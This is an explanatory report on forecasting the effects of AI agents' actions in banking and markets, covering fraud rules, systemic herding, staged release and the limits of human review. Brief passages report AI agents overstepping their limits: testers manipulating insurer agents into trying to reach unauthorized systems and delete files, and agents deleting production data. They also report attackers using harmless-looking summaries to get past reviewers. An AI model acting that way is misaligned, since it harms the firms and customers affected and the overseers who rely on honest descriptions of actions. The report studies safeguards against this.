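An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations compared with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. The earlier predictor had learned that no variable affected any other, but this didn't show up in the test because the test involved only immediate effects. The Transformer had failed mainly because the test used larger values than those in its training data. When the test values were within the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

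The new results are also limited because they come from artificial systems that follow the same kind of rules the structured predictor assumes. In these systems, every variable is visible and the planner knows exactly which variables each action changes. Madapathi calls this the most favourable setting for the method and did not test language models. Real companies have more variables, and nobody has a complete list of them.

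### How long the fraud rule stays profitable

The estimate that the fraud rule breaks even on day 52 assumed that its savings halve every 30 days. The bank would not know that figure in advance. If the halving time could be anywhere from 15 to 90 days, the rule could start losing money on any day between day 26 and day 155. (The range is invented, like the other figures.)

| Savings halve every | Net on day 1 | Net on day 60 | Starts losing money | Total over 90 days |
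|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | +$19,500 | −$7,200 | Day 26 | −$180,000 |
| 30 days | +$20,200 | −$1,600 | Day 52 | +$320,000 |
| 90 days | +$20,700 | +$9,800 | Day 155 | +$1,130,000 |

If its other estimates are right, the bank can forecast the net on day 1 closely, because the three forecasts differ by only about $1,100. By day 60 they differ by $17,000 a day, and over 90 days the bank can't tell whether the rule will make or lose money.

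If the bank learned about fraud at once, it could soon narrow this range. After two weeks, daily savings would be about $15,700 with the shortest halving time and $26,900 with the longest. But if the figures take 60 days to arrive, the bank won't see that difference until day 74. By then, with the shortest halving time, the rule would have been losing money for seven weeks.

### When distant effects are easier to predict

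Some later effects are easier to predict than earlier ones. *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tested world models on simple physical tasks, found that prediction errors fell at longer horizons when an object was spinning. This is probably because the object eventually came to rest, and predicting that an object will stay still is easier than predicting its exact position while it turns.

Totals can also be easier to predict than their parts because random variation partly cancels out. If an average of 200 frauds happen independently each day, the daily number typically varies by about 14, or 7%, while the monthly total of 6,000 typically varies by about 77, or 1.3%. Only independent variation cancels out this way, so a monthly total would still be hard to predict if a new kind of attack could raise the number every day.

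Constraints also make some distant effects predictable. In the earlier payroll example, it may be hard to guess who will first notice the deleted table, but the job will almost certainly fail on payday unless somebody restores the table.

The fraud rule has a limit of this kind. If the bank never updates the rule, the rule's savings can shrink towards zero, but its costs stay at $9,100 a day. After a year, the rule would lose about $9,100 a day with the shortest halving time and $7,300 with the longest. These forecasts differ by only $1,800, compared with $17,000 on day 60. The bank can therefore be much more confident that an unchanged rule will be losing money after a year than after two months.

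## Systemic effects: many agents, shared suppliers and markets

The estimates for the fraud rule so far assume that only one bank adopts it. But rival banks may have AI agents trained on similar payments, perhaps built on the same model, and those agents could propose much the same rule in the same month. Checking each bank's proposal separately could correctly show that each is acceptable on its own, yet miss the harm the rules would do together.

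### When differences stop cancelling out

Suppose that n trading agents each buy or sell in the same market. Each agent's order averages zero over time and has a standard deviation of s. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' orders, the variance of the total is

n s² [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The n s² comes from the agents' own variation. The rest comes from pairs of agents that tend to buy or sell at the same time. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, indicates the typical size of the total:

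| Correlation between agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10s | 32s |
| 0.05 | 24s | 226s |
| 0.5 | 71s | 707s |

If 100 agents act independently, most of their buying and selling cancels out, so the total is typically only ten times as large as one agent's order. If their orders have a correlation of 0.5, the total is about 71 times as large as one order. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between two agents, makes the total for 1,000 agents about seven times as large as it would be if they acted independently.

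Each agent's own orders vary by the same amount in every row, so even someone with a perfect model of one agent could not tell the rows apart. Estimating ρ requires observing several agents at once. Observing them on ordinary days may not be enough, because agents that usually differ may react alike to a shock.

### Two banks that refuse the same customer

The fraud rule would wrongly block 2,000 of the bank's 1 million daily payments, so a payment has about a 0.2% chance of wrongful refusal. Suppose a refused customer then tries a card from another bank whose rule has the same error rate. If the two banks' errors are independent, both wrongly refuse the customer 0.002 × 0.002 of the time, or 4 times in a million. If both banks use the same model and make the same errors, both wrongly refuse the customer 2,000 times in a million, or 500 times as often.

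For anything in between, the chance that both refuse is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each bank's chance of a wrongful refusal and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of only 0.1 gives about 204 double refusals in a million, or 51 times as many as with independent errors. Banks with separate models would probably not be fully independent either, because a customer's first purchase in a foreign country may look suspicious to both.

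Each bank would measure the same 0.2% in all these cases, and replaying its past payments would produce the same forecast of 2,000 blocks a day. The cases differ for the customer, who loses a minute if a second card works but may be unable to pay for a hotel room if both cards are refused.

The bank's finances could even improve as this harm gets worse. The bank expects to lose 20 customers a day, but those customers have less reason to switch if other banks refuse them too. A consequence model that measured only the bank's money would then count these overlapping refusals as a saving.

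Correlation also affects the benefits. A shared model that detects a stolen identity can block it at every bank, but a fraudster who learns to evade the model can do so at every bank too. If the rule drives fraudsters to a rival bank, part of the $30,000 that the first bank saves each day becomes the rival's loss. A trial at one bank therefore can't show how much total fraud would fall if every bank adopted the rule.

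### Forced sales and falling prices

Market prices can connect firms that have never dealt with one another. Suppose that 100 funds each hold $1 billion of the same bonds and have borrowed $800 million to buy them. Their lenders allow each fund to hold bonds worth at most five times its own money. (These numbers are invented.) The price of the bonds then falls by 2%:

1. Each fund loses $20 million, which leaves it with $980 million of bonds and $180 million of its own money.
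2. The lenders' limit is now 5 × $180 million, or $900 million, so each fund has to sell $80 million of bonds.
3. If every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.1%, the funds' combined sales of $8 billion lower it by another 0.8%.
4. The new losses force the funds to sell again.

Each round is smaller than the one before, and the price ends up about 3.2% below where it started. If every $1 billion of sales lowered the price by 0.2% instead, the total fall would be about 6.5%. Doubling the effect of a sale nearly quadruples the extra fall, from 1.2 percentage points to 4.5.

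A fund that considered only its own first sale would predict almost none of this, because selling $80 million lowers the price by 0.008%. The fund also can't avoid the problem by keeping its assets, because its lenders require it to sell.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes how hedge funds reduced their borrowing and positions after conflict broke out in the Middle East in late February, which amplified movements in the yields on British government bonds. Markets coped, partly because other kinds of funds had become more resilient in recent years. But the report warns that a small number of hedge funds use a lot of borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets.

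Funds without debt can also be forced to sell if enough of their investors want their money back. According to Realtid's *ECB varnar*, Boris Vujčić, the vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said on 16 November 2026 that a rapid fall in the value of AI companies could lead to large withdrawals, forced sales and more stress in the markets.

People caused spirals like these long before AI agents existed. Agents could make them worse by behaving alike, depending on the same suppliers, or acting too fast for anyone to intervene.

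### Similar behaviour

Agents may reach the same decision because they share a model, training data or a goal. This can also happen when agents only give advice. If the human managers of 100 funds ask the same model whether to sell, and usually follow its advice, their trades will be correlated.

The scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the European Union's financial system, have warned that firms with similar AI models could react to shocks in the same way and reinforce price movements. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports this warning and a related finding that trading programs learned to collude in a simulated market without communicating.

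Herding and collusion need different checks. Agents that ignore one another can still herd if they all respond to the same news. Collusion depends on how agents respond to one another's actions, so testing each agent alone in a sandbox would not reveal it.

### Shared suppliers

Firms that behave differently can still fail together if they depend on the same supplier. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance (also an invented figure) of an outage on a given day. On average, one firm is down each day, whether or not the firms share a supplier. If their suppliers fail independently, the chance that ten or more firms are down on the same day is less than 1 in 10 million. If they all depend on one supplier and go down only when it does, that chance is 1 in 100, and every such outage takes down all 100 firms.

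On 19 July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the update referred to 21 input values, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st position. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

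CrowdStrike could probably have discovered the crash by loading the update on one ordinary Windows computer. Predicting the scale of the disruption would have required knowing much more, including which organizations used the software on important machines and who depended on those organizations. A bank could have listed CrowdStrike among its own dependencies without knowing that its payment processor relied on CrowdStrike too.

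A supplier can also become unavailable without any technical fault. In June 2026, a US export-control directive covering two advanced AI models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. The Brussels Times reports that access to one model returned weeks later, while only organizations vetted by the US administration could use the other. The provider's record of outages would not have helped a European firm estimate this risk.

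### Speed

Speed leaves people less time to notice a problem and stop it, though it doesn't make agents behave alike. The standard example is the "flash crash" in American markets on 6 May 2010. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on it that September.

By their account, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program was set to target 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth with each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This extra volume made the program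 sell faster, even though there were hardly any new buyers.

The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. Trading then stopped automatically for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

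The company's experience would have been misleading. It had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time. On 6 May the sale took 20 minutes, in a market already under stress. A consequence model would have needed to predict how other traders' programs would respond to the sale, and how the selling program would then respond to them.

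The regulators' explanation is disputed. The exchange where the contracts traded denied that the sale had caused the crash, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to it by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Whatever the cause, the five-minute fall would have been too fast for most human supervisors to understand as it happened.

Faster attacks also make it harder to decide when to install security repairs. The ESRB warned in July 2026 that the time between the first use of a software flaw and large-scale automated attacks could shrink from weeks to hours, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026). Banks have to test a repair before applying it to an essential service, and attackers, who can use a flaw as soon as they find it, may strike in the meantime. But if thousands of firms install a supplier's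 repair within hours and it turns out to be faulty, the result could resemble the CrowdStrike outage.

### Methods for predicting systemic effects

A network contagion model follows losses from one firm to the next. In an invented example, bank A owes $60 million to bank B and $30 million to bank C, and B owes $40 million to C. B can absorb losses of $50 million and C can absorb $60 million. If A fails and repays nothing, B loses $60 million and fails too. C then loses $30 million from A and $40 million from B, which is more than it can absorb.

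C could have survived the failure of either borrower alone. It knows what A and B owe it, but not how much B has lent to A, so it can't tell that the two are likely to fail together. The result also depends heavily on how much lenders recover. If A repaid half of its debts, B would lose only $30 million, and neither B nor C would fail.

Contagion models usually follow fixed rules about who pays whom. Some also include forced sales, which requires data on what each firm owns and how much a sale moves the price. These models are less useful when firms change their behaviour during a crisis, for instance by refusing to lend to one another.

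Agent-based simulation can include such changes. A researcher writes a small program for each bank, fund or trader, with rules for how it reacts to prices and to the others, and runs the programs together many times. Herding or a crash can then emerge even though nobody wrote it into the rules. However, the results depend on those rules, and several sets of rules may fit the same past data but lead to different predictions about a new shock. *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, a 2025 review, concludes that these models effectively complement central banks' other tools but could be improved.

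In a system-wide stress test, a regulator describes a shock, each firm reports how it would respond, and the regulator works out the combined effect and asks again. Unlike an ordinary stress test of one bank, this lets firms react to each other's responses. In the Bank of England's first such exercise, completed in 2024, some funds planned to borrow from banks that turned out to be unwilling to lend. The Bank's second exercise examines private credit and other private markets.

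| Method | What it needs | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network contagion model | Who owes what to whom, what each firm owns, and how much it can lose | Changes in behaviour during a crisis |
| Agent-based simulation | Realistic rules for each kind of firm, and data to test them | Reactions that the rules do not allow |
| System-wide stress test | Detailed answers from many firms, over several rounds | Shocks unlike the scenario, and decisions that firms would make only in a real panic |

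A single firm can't supply most of this information, because loans, trading positions and supplier contracts are confidential, as are the instructions and data that a rival gives its agents. Regulators can demand some of it, but they have gaps too, especially where a supplier isn't a financial firm. Britain has a scheme for overseeing suppliers whose failure could threaten its financial system, but it covers only those the Treasury has designated. In a 1 April letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) referred to preparations for the first designations but said none had yet taken place.

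The bank could still calculate that two equally strict banks would both refuse a customer between 4 and 2,000 times in a million, if their errors are not negatively correlated. It could also ask its fraud model's supplier how many other banks use the model. Someone with data from several banks could narrow the range by counting how often two banks refuse the same person, though matching people across banks would raise privacy problems.

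### Simulating herds of AI agents

Researchers can copy an AI agent into a simulation, which they can't do with a person. If several funds build trading agents on the same commercial language model, a central bank can put that model in an artificial market instead of guessing at rules for how it behaves. But the copy is only approximate without the instructions, tools and data that each fund adds.

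Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in the April letter that the Bank was developing simulation methods with foreign counterparts. The aim is to learn when AI agents would herd and so worsen a period of stress. The work could also explore remedies, such as including public policy aims in the goals that firms give their agents.

In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, announced a project of this kind with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will place language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out how the models interpret information and divide their money, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. In late August, BIS still listed the project as ongoing and its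 report as forthcoming.

A smaller experiment, which already has results, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the ECB in May 2026). Withdrawals can force a fund to sell assets at a loss, which hurts the investors who stay, so an investor may withdraw from a healthy fund just because others seem likely to.

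The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how well each choice has paid. The other used language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation.

| State of the fund's investments | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All withdrew | None withdrew |
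| Intermediate | Prone to excessive withdrawals | Unpredictable, with little coordination |

Anand and colleagues attribute the excessive withdrawals to the "hot stove effect". An investor that loses money by staying becomes less likely to stay again, and so rarely discovers that staying usually pays. The lender in the previous section, which never lent to type A, had the same problem. One such investor would only look too cautious, but if all of a fund's investors behaved this way, the fund would collapse unnecessarily.

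The language models' results are evidence that agents of the same type do not always herd. In the intermediate cases, their decisions differed because they had different beliefs about the situation, which made the outcome hard to forecast but also prevented a unanimous rush to withdraw. However, this is only one highly simplified game, and real agents would also react to news, prices and borrowed money. Their decisions might be much more correlated if they all read the same alarming headline.

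### Official warnings and the extent of use

Central bankers have been concerned about these risks since before agents were common in finance. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an ECB article, warned that widespread use of AI could increase herding, and that a concentrated group of suppliers could increase operational risk. The warnings became more frequent and more specific in 2026:

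| Date | Speaker or author | Main concern | Statement about present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Breeden, Bank of England | Risks are likely to increase, perhaps rapidly | Financial firms do not yet use advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk |
| 30 June | Breeden, Bank of England | Agents that respond alike could amplify volatility | Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, such as research |
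| 1 October | Christine Lagarde, ECB | Risks from trading, cyberattacks and geopolitics could make one another worse | 5% of asset managers give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades |
| 16 November | Michael Barr, US Federal Reserve | Herding, market manipulation by self-learning programs, and faster bank runs | |
| 18 November | ECB study | Shared technology exposes firms to common risks, even when they use it for different tasks | Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and managing portfolios |

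Breeden (2026) made the June statements in *Agents of change*, a speech at an ECB conference, and also suggested that central banks might use a digital twin of the financial system to simulate how firms interact. Lagarde, the ECB's president, gave the 5% figure in her speech *Where AI risks meet* and, according to ECO, acknowledged that the share could rise.

Barr's warning about bank runs concerns agents that work for ordinary customers. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he said even legitimate agents could move customers' money fast enough to overwhelm traditional safeguards. According to the article, 87% of the people surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report cited AI as a major risk. The respondents also worried about cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in the stock market, so the figure does not measure concern about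 trading agents specifically.

The ECB study, by Christian Weistroffer, is the most relevant to the fraud rule because it covers fraud detection. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes Weistroffer's concern about firms' reliance on a small number of AI providers. In the two-bank example, a shared model can cause double refusals even when the service is working normally. If the provider has an outage, both banks could lose their fraud checks at once, along with anything else they run on its models.

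There is fairly good evidence that autonomous use is limited in trading, but estimates depend on what people count. A report on Breeden's June speech, carried by Euronext, cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. This is consistent with Lagarde's 5%, because a firm can use agents to summarize research or answer customers without letting them influence its investments. Older kinds of AI are also much more common in trading than the 5% might suggest. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning trading programs account for 60% to 70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets.

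The share of firms that use agents is also a poor measure of systemic risk. If the 5% of asset managers are large and their agents behave alike, they could move prices more than a much bigger group of small managers whose agents behave differently from one another. Regulators would need to know how much money the agents control, how much of it is borrowed, and how similar their decisions are when markets are under stress. A survey can provide the first two figures, but measuring the third requires experiments such as Project Logos or data from a real shock.

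## Deciding whether to act on an uncertain prediction

The forecasts for the fraud rule are in dollars, blocked payments, minutes of waiting and lost customers, but the bank has to give its agent a single answer. The bank can run the action, change it, try it on a small scale, ask a person, or refuse it. Several decision rules are available, and they can produce different answers from the same forecasts.

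### Four decision rules

A weighted sum converts every effect into one unit, usually money, multiplies each by its probability and adds up the results. A hard limit rules out any action whose forecast crosses a fixed line, whatever its benefits. A worst-case rule compares actions by their worst plausible outcomes, ignoring how likely those outcomes are. A preference for reversible actions favours the action whose harm would be easiest to undo.

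Suppose the bank has the staff for only one of two projects over the next 90 days. One is the stricter fraud rule. If its savings are equally likely to halve every 15, 30 or 90 days, the totals in the earlier table average $423,000. The other is to send customers' payment records to an outside company that detects fraud. This would gain $400,000 without blocking any more legitimate payments, but it carries a 1% chance of a leak that costs $10 million, so the expected gain is $300,000. The bank also counts each blocked payment as $1 of harm to cardholders and shops. The fraud rule would block 180,000 of them, which lowers its score to $243,000. (The figures for the second project and the $1 are invented too.)

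| Decision rule | Stricter fraud rule | Sharing the records | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +$243,000 | +$300,000 | Sharing |
| Limit of 1,000 more blocked payments a day | 2,000, over the limit | None | Sharing |
| Worst case | −$180,000 | −$9.6 million | Fraud rule |
| Reversibility | The bank can withdraw the rule | Nobody can recall leaked records | Fraud rule |

The weighted sum depends on the $1 figure, and nobody can observe the right value. At any value below 68 cents, the fraud rule would rank first. A weighted sum also lets the bank's gains outweigh harm to people who receive none of them. Hard limits prevent that, but the result depends just as much on which limit is chosen. For example, a ban on sending customer data outside the bank would reverse the ranking.

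The worst-case rule would reject sharing the records even if the chance of a leak were one in a million. Taken literally, the worst-case rule would also reject the fraud rule, because doing nothing is the baseline and always scores zero.

Being able to reverse an action helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. If the fraud rule's savings halve every 15 days and the bank withdraws it on day 26, when it stops making money, the bank gains about $220,000 instead of losing $180,000. But if complete fraud figures take 60 days to arrive, the figures for day 26 won't be available until day 86, when the rule will have lost about $145,000 overall.

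No single rule is adequate, but a bank can combine them:

- Refuse the action if a cautious forecast crosses a hard limit and no change would fix that.
- Change it if another version avoids most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit, such as sending payment records without names or card numbers.
- Try it on a small scale if people can undo the likely harms and a trial would reveal them.
- Ask a person if the harm would be hard to undo, or if the answer depends on how much weight other people's losses deserve.
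- Run it if even a cautious forecast is within the limits and better than doing nothing.

A program outside the agent should enforce the answer, because agents often ignore predictions.

### What a small trial can prove

Staged release means applying a change to a small share of cases first, then to more cases if the measurements stay good. The bank might apply its rule to a random 5% of payments, then 25%, 50% and finally all of them.

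If an action fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it sees one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

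The number of independent trials, n, is easy to overestimate. A 30-day trial on 5% of payments covers 1.5 million payments. If payments fail independently, a trial with no failures puts the failure rate below 2 in a million. But an overloaded server or a corrupted file can affect a whole day's payments at once. For failures like these, the bank has only 30 trials, so a clean record shows only that they happen on fewer than about 10% of days. If organized gangs attack the bank twice a year, the trial may not include an attack.

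The fraud rule's effect on the call centre exposes another weakness. At 5% of payments, the rule blocks 100 more legitimate payments a day, which leads to 10 extra calls. The queue formula gives these times at each stage:

| Share of payments | Extra calls a day | Average time waiting and talking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8 minutes |
| 5% | 10 | 5.0 minutes |
| 25% | 50 | 5.8 minutes |
| 50% | 100 | 7.2 minutes |
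| 75% | 150 | 9.6 minutes |
| All | 200 | 14.4 minutes |

The trial raises the time by about 3%, while full adoption triples it. Nobody would notice the 10 calls, since the daily total at a centre that receives 1,800 calls a day typically varies by about 42. An analyst who measured the increase in time exactly and multiplied it by 20 would still predict 8.1 minutes at full scale instead of 14.4.

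The bank can learn more from the trial by measuring how many blocked customers phone. In 30 days the trial would block 3,000 legitimate payments. If 300 of those customers phoned, the bank could be 95% confident that full adoption would add between 179 and 221 calls a day. It could then put that range into the queue formula, which predicts a queue of 12 to 18 minutes.

Adaptation by fraudsters is harder to detect. A fraudster whose payment fails during the trial can try again, with a 95% chance that the new rule won't apply to the next attempt. Fraudsters therefore have little reason to change their methods, so the savings may hold steady throughout the trial and start to shrink only after full release. Applying the rule to every payment in one region would give them a stronger reason to adapt, but some would move to another region. A partial remedy is to treat full release as another trial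 and have the rule expire after a month unless somebody renews it.

A trial also costs money, because each day at 5% gives up 95% of the rule's $20,900 daily net gain. Over 30 days, that would come to about $600,000 if the savings would otherwise have held steady. The trial is worth that cost only if at least one of its possible results would change the bank's decision.

### Which actions need a person's approval

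The Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June, suggests that financial firms define which actions their agents may never take and which need a person's approval. Actions that need approval include high-risk ones and steps outside the original task. For payments above a certain value, the draft suggests approval by one or two people. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its guidance is not binding.

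Later that month, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". This is compatible with the Board's draft, which calls real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as their use grows. Any disagreement is about which actions need a human in the loop.

The Financial Stability Board's final version, published on 15 October, tells firms to set their own clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and to oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts, so firms will have to keep revising their triggers.

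The triggers shouldn't depend on the agent choosing to ask. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a Board case study in which testers at a large life insurer found they could manipulate agents into trying to reach unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

Another case study, in the June draft, closely resembles the fraud rule example. A large international bank uses an agent to look for new fraud patterns and propose rules to stop them. The bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and, according to the draft, has helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. This is encouraging, but losses might have changed anyway, and the case study doesn't give the number of legitimate payments blocked or proposals rejected. Rules are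 good candidates for human approval because one decision covers thousands of payments.

### How well reviewers catch errors

*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts could find errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Checking video ratings is very different from approving an agent's actions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

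Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, while approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest.

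Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, their code would have earned more approvals and needed fewer comments, so the study does not show that reviewers missed more errors. Review can also cause long delays. In the study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine whatever the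 script contains.

A consequence model can help when an approval prompt leaves out what the action would do. In the rebuilt Replit case, "run the tests" sounds harmless, but few people would approve "delete 1,206 production records". Something other than the agent should write the description, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers may use harmless-looking summaries to get past reviewers.

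Reviewers also need the right evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident, but their generic checks missed defects that caused no visible error. For the fraud rule, a reviewer running a generic check might confirm that the rule blocks a known fraudulent payment. It would be more useful to count how many customers the rule would have refused five times last month.

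Choosing the right cases for review can save a lot of work. The same paper reports on two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, however, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while the other needed them to review 29.6%.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human review can become reflexive long before a failure reveals the problem. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything, but a high approval rate could also mean that the agent's proposals are good. Planting harmful proposals among the real ones, as *EduPanel* did with ratings, would distinguish reflexive approval from good proposals. If a reviewer caught all 30 of 30 planted proposals, the 3/n bound would put their miss rate below about 10% for harms of the kind planted. *AI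 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, so the planted proposals should include rare cases.

### The cost of asking and refusing

Whether to run an action, ask for a review or refuse it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. As an invented example, suppose a harmful action would cost $10,000, refusing a harmless one would cost $100 in lost work and delay, and a review costs $5. If p is the probability of harm, running the action has an expected cost of 10,000p and refusing it has an expected cost of 100(1 − p). Without a reviewer, a company should therefore refuse the action if p is above about 1%.

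For a reviewer as good as *EduPanel*'s experts, who miss 56% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of correct cases, the expected cost of asking is

5 + 0.56 × 10,000p + 0.10 × 100(1 − p)

Comparing the three costs gives these ranges for p:

| Reviewer | Run | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 44% of harmful actions, rejects 10% of harmless ones | Below 0.34% | 0.34% to 1.5% | Above 1.5% |
| Makes no mistakes | Below 0.05% | 0.05% to 95% | Above 95% |

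If the reviewer is perfect, asking for approval is the best choice for almost any doubtful action. The more realistic reviewer misses more than half of the harmful cases, so asking is best only for a narrow range of probabilities of harm, and an action with a 5% chance of harm is too dangerous to leave to that reviewer. A company that sends all its riskiest actions for approval assumes that its reviewers are very good.

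The right threshold is also lower when the potential loss is larger. If the harmful action would cost $1 million instead of $10,000, a company without a reviewer should refuse at a 0.01% probability of harm instead of 1%. GuardedAct uses the same threshold regardless of how much a failure would cost.

When harm is rare, most alarms are false, as with Aether's warnings about network changes. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, a reviewer with *EduPanel*'s error rates would stop about four of the harmful actions and 99 of the harmless ones.

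A partial check can save more time per minute spent than a full one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a draft with nine figures, where looking up each figure takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. In the paper's tests, AI reviewers that were allowed only one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, apparently because they could often tell which figure looked wrong. At that rate, a single lookup is worthwhile if more than about 1.6% of drafts contain an error. Each result comes from only 25 faulty drafts, and human reviewers might do better or worse.

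### Permissions, backups and undo

A company could reasonably skip most of this forecasting and spend the money on narrow permissions, backups and ways to undo changes. These protect against mistakes nobody thought of, which a consequence model can't do. In the PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions, the data survived because copies existed where the agents could not reach them, and nobody had to predict what the particular command would do. The Financial Stability Board's draft also recommends giving agents only the access their tasks require, and suggests keeping them from operating payment systems directly.

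But backups restore a company's own data, and many harms happen elsewhere. A backup cannot make leaked records secret again. A bank may be unable to recover a payment once the recipient has moved the money, and restoring PocketOS's database did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday. The Board warns that people may find it "difficult or impossible" to put right what an agent did without authorization. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats outside consequences that remain after a system has been restored as a separate kind of failure, with its own harms to measure.

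The bank's agent needs permission to change fraud rules to do its job, but that permission covers disastrous rules as well as good ones. The bank could limit how many extra payments a new rule may block, but to choose the limit, it would have to predict the effects of blocking those payments.

A company that has neither good backups nor good predictions should start with the backups, because they work even when its predictions are wrong. It can then focus on predicting the effects it can't undo. It can also make more actions reversible by adding a delay, as Railway did when it began keeping deleted volumes for 48 hours. A bank could hold an agent's first payment to a new recipient for a day, though honest recipients would have to wait for their money.

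### Scoring predictions afterwards

To find out how well its model predicts consequences, a company has to save each forecast before the action runs, along with the date when the outcome should be known. Otherwise people will tend to remember the forecasts that came true.

The basic test for probabilities is calibration. If a model gives many actions a 10% chance of harm, about 10% of them should turn out to be harmful. The test for quantities is how often the outcome falls inside the forecast range. If 90% ranges for the number of blocked payments contain only 60% of the outcomes, the ranges are too narrow.

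A calibrated model can still be useless for deciding which actions to stop. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful. A model that gives every action a 1% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the harmful actions from the rest. A second model gives 100 actions an 8% chance, and 8 of those are harmful. It gives the other 900 a chance of about 0.2%, and 2 of those are harmful. This model is also calibrated, and reviewing the 100 higher-risk actions would cover 8 of the 10 harmful ones.

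The Brier score, a common overall measure, is almost the same for the two models. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of harm and y is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if not. Lower is better. The useless model scores 0.0099 and the useful one 0.0094, because both are nearly right about the hundreds of harmless actions. When harm is rare, a company should therefore also report the share of harmful actions its model flagged.

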